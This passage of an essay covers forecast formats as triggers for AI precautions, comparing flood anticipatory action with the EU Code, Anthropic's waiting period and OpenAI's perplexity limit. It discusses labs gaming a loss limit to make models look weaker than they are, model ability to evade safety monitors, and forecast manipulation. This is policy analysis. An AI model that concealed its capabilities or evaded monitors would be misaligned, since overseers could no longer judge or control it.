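| End of 2027 | 5% to 25% | 21% | 35% |
| End of 2028 | 5% to 75% | between 21% and 69% | 40% |
| End of 2029 | 50% to 75% | 69% | 45% |

The answers for 2027 and 2029 contradict the quantiles, since no distribution with these quantiles could produce either answer. A direct answer of 15% for 2027 would have been within the range the quantiles allow, even though it differs from the estimate of 21%, which depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

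The direct answers are too high for the near deadline and too low for the distant one, which suggests that the forecaster adjusted too little for the extra time. They give a 35% chance that the record will reach 40 hours by the end of 2027, and only another 10% chance that it will first do so in 2028 or 2029. But the quantiles could also be wrong, for instance if the forecaster was thinking of METR's better-known 50% time horizon, which is longer.

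The organiser should first check for a misreading of that kind, then show the forecaster both sets of numbers and let them change either one. If the forecaster keeps the quantiles and changes the deadline probabilities to 22%, 48% and 68%, the implied median date is early February 2029, with a 32% chance of a date after 2029 or never. The organiser then doesn't need to ask a separate date question. The organiser should also keep the original answers, because making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

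If the forecaster isn't available, it is better to publish both figures than to pick one without saying so. The chance of reaching 40 hours by the end of 2027 would be 21% or 35%, depending on the format. Someone who needs a single number could average them, as Grace and colleagues do with their two versions, but the 14-point gap helps show how firm the forecast is.

An organiser who keeps both sets of original answers can also test the formats directly. If the record is 24 hours at the end of 2027, the 35% answer gets a Brier score of 0.12 and the 21% from the quantiles gets 0.04. One result means very little, but with hundreds of forecasters and a few dozen reasonably independent measurements, the organiser could see which format produces better probabilities for the same events.

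## Which formats to use when a forecast triggers a policy

Some precautions take so long to put in place that work on them must start before the danger arrives. An organisation can prepare for this by adopting a trigger, a rule that states in advance which measurement or forecast sets off which action. If the trigger uses a forecast, the best format is usually a deadline question, with the deadline as far away as the precaution takes to complete. A date question also works if forecasters give an early quantile, such as the date by which they see a 10% chance, and not only the median date that people usually quote about advanced AI.

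The limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026 rely on measurements, waiting periods and the companies' own judgement, and hardly use forecasts.

### Measurements, forecasts and calendar dates

A trigger based on a measured quantity might be "start when an AI can complete five-hour tasks". A trigger based on a forecast might be "start when forecasters see a 10% chance of 40-hour tasks within 18 months". A calendar trigger might be "start on January 1, 2028".

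Measured triggers are the easiest to check, but they fire only after AI has reached the threshold. The threshold therefore has to be well below the dangerous level, and deciding how far below requires a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete 40-hour tasks, protection takes 18 months to put in place, and the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months. The length will double three times in those 18 months, so the trigger has to be set at five hours. If the doubling time then falls to three months, AI will get from five hours to 40 in nine months, and protection will be nine months late.

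Growth rates do change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. A threshold chosen to give 18 months' warning at the old pace would have given about nine and a half months at the new pace.

Calendar triggers need neither a measurement nor a forecast, but they don't adjust to how fast AI is progressing. They also need a sensible default if the work isn't finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before each model release. Developers could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time.

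### When acting is worth the cost

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of the harmful event. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average. It is therefore worth acting when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

If protection costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, the threshold for acting is a 10% probability of that loss. Acting on ten separate 10% risks costs $100 million and prevents one $100 million loss on average, so the rule breaks even. On average, nine of the ten alarms are false, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the rule is working as it should.

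L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If the $10 million would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to 0.2.

Now suppose that protection takes 18 months, and let T be the time until the event. To have protection in place before the chance that the event has happened exceeds 10%, the organisation should start as soon as

P(T ≤ 18 months) ≥ 0.1.

If a policy triggers when an event has at least a 10% chance of happening within 18 months, it triggers when the 10% quantile of the date forecast is no more than 18 months away. The policy can therefore use either a deadline question, which gives the probability directly, or a date question, which gives the quantile.

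The rule limits the chance of being caught unprotected, but it is a simplification, because an event in month 12 would come before the protection was ready. An exact calculation would compare starting today with starting a month from now. That choice matters only if the event happens between months 18 and 19, so the organisation would weigh the probability of the event happening in that month against whatever it saves by waiting. It can get that probability from a full date distribution or two deadline questions, but not from one deadline question.

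### How errors in a forecast affect the trigger

Suppose the right forecast for when some dangerous capability will arrive is a bell curve with a median of four years from now and a standard deviation of two years. A forecaster gives the same median but a standard deviation of one year, a typical case of overprecision.

| Standard deviation | Chance within 18 months | 10% quantile | Does the trigger fire? |
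|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11% | 17 months away | Yes |
| 1 year | 0.6% | 33 months away | No |

Both forecasters would report a median of four years, so a policymaker who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether to act. If nobody learned anything new, the second forecaster's trigger would fire about 15 months later. By the time the protection was ready, the true chance that the event had already happened would be 26% instead of the intended 10%.

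A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still badly underestimate small probabilities. Forecasting 0.6% when the true probability is 10.6% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. The log score is more sensitive to this error, so it is better for choosing forecasters when a policy has a low trigger threshold.

The way forecasts are combined can also affect whether the policy is triggered. Suppose one forecaster gives a median of two years and another gives six, each with a standard deviation of one year. Averaging their quantiles produces a curve centred on four years with a standard deviation of one year, which gives a 0.6% chance of the event within 18 months, the same as in the table. Averaging their distributions gives 15%, because the first forecaster sees a 31% chance, and only this method triggers the policy.

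Even the shape of the curve matters this close to the threshold. A bell curve centred four years from now with a standard deviation of two years puts 2.3% of its probability before today. Removing that impossible part and rescaling the rest lowers the chance within 18 months from 11% to 8.5%, which is too low to trigger the policy. Asking directly for the chance within 18 months avoids this problem because nobody has to choose a curve.

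People make different errors on deadline questions, mainly because they adjust their answers too little for the length of time. In the earlier example about 40-hour tasks, a trigger set at 30% would fire on the forecaster's direct answer for the end of 2027, but not on the probability implied by the same person's quantiles. The response scale can matter even more. A 1% trigger based on the public's estimates of extinction risk would fire if people answered in percentages but not if they answered in odds.

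A policy that relies on forecasts should therefore specify the question wording, the response scale, the forecasters and the method of combining their answers before anyone forecasts. The organiser may also want to ask for both the probability that the event happens by the deadline and the date by which it has a 10% chance of happening. If the two answers support different decisions about whether to act, the organiser can go back to the forecasters before spending the money.

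### Flood forecasts that release money

Aid agencies already use triggers like these in what they call anticipatory action. Donors agree on a plan and a budget in advance, and a forecast triggers the release of the money before the disaster.

In 2020 the United Nations tried this for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, using a two-stage trigger. Agencies began to prepare if a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood, up to 15 days ahead. The main funding followed if Bangladesh's own forecasting centre predicted, five days ahead, that the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above its danger level. The first stage was triggered on July 4 and the second on July 11, releasing about $5.2 million from the UN's emergency fund, and severe flooding followed.

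That was a hit, but one hit isn't enough to estimate how often the trigger would give false alarms. If the 50% forecasts were calibrated, fewer than half of the first-stage alarms should be false. Tornado warnings in the United States have a much longer record, and roughly seven in ten are false alarms. That rate is easy to defend because spending half an hour in a basement is a small burden compared with being caught outside in a tornado.

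The Bangladesh scheme also shows why it helps to split a response into stages. Early preparation is fairly cheap, so starting unnecessarily doesn't waste much. The expensive step can wait for a shorter-range forecast, which should be more accurate. Staging works less well for AI precautions that need 18 months of continuous work, but a company could still set a lower probability threshold for starting planning and hiring than for starting construction.

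### Rules and proposals for AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to using date forecasts. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. They can give a time range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

But the code doesn't tie any action to a particular probability, and a time range without a confidence level is hard to use. "Between 2027 and 2029" might be a 50% range or a 95% range. If a company said it was an 80% range with equal chances of missing on either side, its start would be the 10% quantile, which is the date used by a trigger with a threshold of 0.1. The EU could make the estimates much more useful by also asking for the confidence level.

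*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

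The waiting period is a calendar rule, but when it starts depends on judgement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment as covering each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Someone at Anthropic has to decide which models do that and when their training has ended. The extra delay to pretraining depends even more on judgement, because Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied.

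Forecasts are still useful for choosing the length of the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because companies could continue their research with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The exact figures deserve little weight because the same group's August forecasts badly missed the speed-up that followed, but the reason for the short delay is plausible even if the model's dates are wrong.

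#### The perplexity limit

OpenAI favours a limit on a measured quantity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that labs agree on evolving limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average log score of those forecasts with its sign flipped, so lower is better. Forecasting platforms use the same log score to grade people's forecasts.

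KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests models on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, that means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A score of 0.69 would mean about 50%.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using this number across the industry. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, labs would stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached some milestone. The forecast is used only to suggest where the danger may begin and includes no probability, and the limit itself would depend on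 a measurement.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit because it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

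| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same problem. They have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan wants labs to track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These match the danger better than loss does, but like loss they are measurements, so they give early warning only if the thresholds leave enough time to act.

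| Rule or proposal | What sets off the action | How it uses forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh flood scheme | Predicted river flow and water level | The forecast releases the money |
| EU Code of Practice | No set probability or date | Companies report expected timelines |
| Anthropic's waiting period | The end of training, then 14 days | Not part of the rule |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | A measured loss | A rough guide to where danger may begin |
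| Kaplan's alternative | Three kinds of measurement | Not part of the rule |

None of the AI rules is triggered when a forecast reaches a stated probability. This is reasonable, because outsiders can audit a measurement more easily than a forecast, and a company is unlikely to halt a project worth billions because a panel's forecast rose from 9% to 10%. But a precaution that takes 18 months has to start before the measurement reaches the dangerous level, so companies that choose a measured trigger still need to forecast.

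### Gaming the measure

Companies usually want their models to get good scores, but a limit gives them a reason to make a model look worse than it is. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a lab could worsen a model's loss with almost no effort and without making the model any weaker.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if the test text contained a single Z, however good its other predictions were.

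An auditor could fix that trick by putting a floor under the probabilities, as Metaculus does for its forecasters. Subtler tricks are harder to catch. A lab might train the model to predict several tokens at once, or use training data that worsens the loss in a way that later training can't easily undo. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out any hidden ability. They expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming, but admit it may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming.

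Labs can also get different scores without trying to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 1,800, its loss is 0.51, and it appears to be far beyond the first lab's limit. Scoring both models on the same text and dividing by the number of characters would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

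The bigger problem is that a lab can obey the limit and still make progress in ways it doesn't cover. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capability scores of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, a limit would delay progress by a useful amount but not stop it. A capability 12 months away at the current pace would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34.

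Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over. One reason to doubt it is that the developers of those models had no limit to avoid. Under a real limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment, and progress might then run at more than 52% of the usual pace. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train and then make a sudden jump when the limit was lifted.

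Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but support the limit anyway. They think an incomplete limit would still slow capabilities, and that labs could add further restrictions later. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused training methods.

A trigger based on computing power instead can miss important models. According to Faisal, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a trigger that counted only those training runs would have missed these models. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute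 more efficiently.

### Manipulating the forecast

Forecasts have a similar weakness, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 12%, and a forecast of 10% or more triggers a costly policy. Reporting 9% would worsen the expected Brier score by (0.12 − 0.09)², or 0.0009. A forecaster who would lose money from the policy would readily accept that penalty.

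Companies that estimate their own timelines have this conflict of interest. An organiser can use independent forecasters and take the median of their probabilities. If eight of ten forecasters say 12% and the other two say 0% to manipulate the result, the mean falls to 9.6% while the median stays at 12%. But an organiser who takes the median also ignores an honest minority who have seen something alarming.

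A prediction market has a different defence against manipulation, which is that other traders can profit by buying when someone pushes a price too low. This works only if those traders have enough money and are confident enough to bet it. A company that would lose $1 billion from a policy might accept a $10 million trading loss to keep the policy from being triggered. Even without manipulation, contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced, which would make a trigger with a low threshold fire too often.

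A gradual response reduces the temptation to manipulate the forecast. If a company spends a little more on security with each percentage point of risk, lowering the forecast from 12% to 9% reduces spending only slightly. With a single threshold between those two numbers, the same change determines whether the company acts.

### Disputes about whether the trigger has fired

Vague wording does more harm in a policy trigger than in a forecasting tournament, where an organiser can annul a vague question. When a trigger is vague, people argue over whether it has been met while the time for protection runs out.

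The perplexity proposal has several gaps of this kind. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A lab that wanted to continue could claim that its newest monitor qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but it can't work as a trigger until someone fills in those details.

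The simplest remedy is to name an independent judge and the data source in advance. Larsen and colleagues make their support depend on a reasonable third party. The rule should also cover missing data. METR warns that it may skip some models, so a trigger that relied on its published time horizons could miss a dangerous advance. If nobody publishes a valid measurement within, say, 60 days, the rule could treat the threshold as crossed. This would give the company a reason to cooperate with the test, whereas the framework that lets developers release a model after a missed deadline gives them a reason to stall.

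### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast that triggers a successful precaution can look like a mistake. Suppose a company will tighten security if forecasters give at least a 10% chance that someone will steal its model within three years. The chance is 30% without the extra security and 5% with it. No forecast can be right in this case, because if forecasters say 30%, the company acts and the chance falls to 5%. If they anticipate this and say 5%, the company does nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

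Asking a conditional question removes the contradiction. Forecasters might estimate a 30% chance of theft if the company doesn't tighten security, and the company then tightens it. The organiser can never score that forecast, because its condition wasn't met. If the company acts on any forecast of 10% or more, only lower forecasts get scored, so a forecaster who exaggerates every serious risk will never be found out.

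For ordinary risks, an organiser could get around this by choosing at random whether to act when the forecast is close to the threshold, where acting is about as good as not acting. Some cases just above 10% would then go without action and provide a fair test. For a catastrophe, even a small expected loss from not acting is too much to accept for better data.

The flood scheme avoids most of the problem because its organisers forecast the river's level rather than the harm a flood would cause. Sending families money doesn't change the water level, so the organisers can score the forecast whether or not they acted on it. An AI company could do the same by forecasting when a model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and using that date to decide when to strengthen its defences. Stronger defences should have little effect on when the model gains that ability.

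This doesn't work when the action is to slow AI development itself, as in the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the forecast would then change the date it predicts. Labs that expected a limit soon might also speed up to train their next model before it applied. Forecasters should estimate the date both with and without the slowdown, and the organiser should record which estimate applies before knowing the outcome. The gap between the two dates is also the best available estimate of how much time the slowdown would add.
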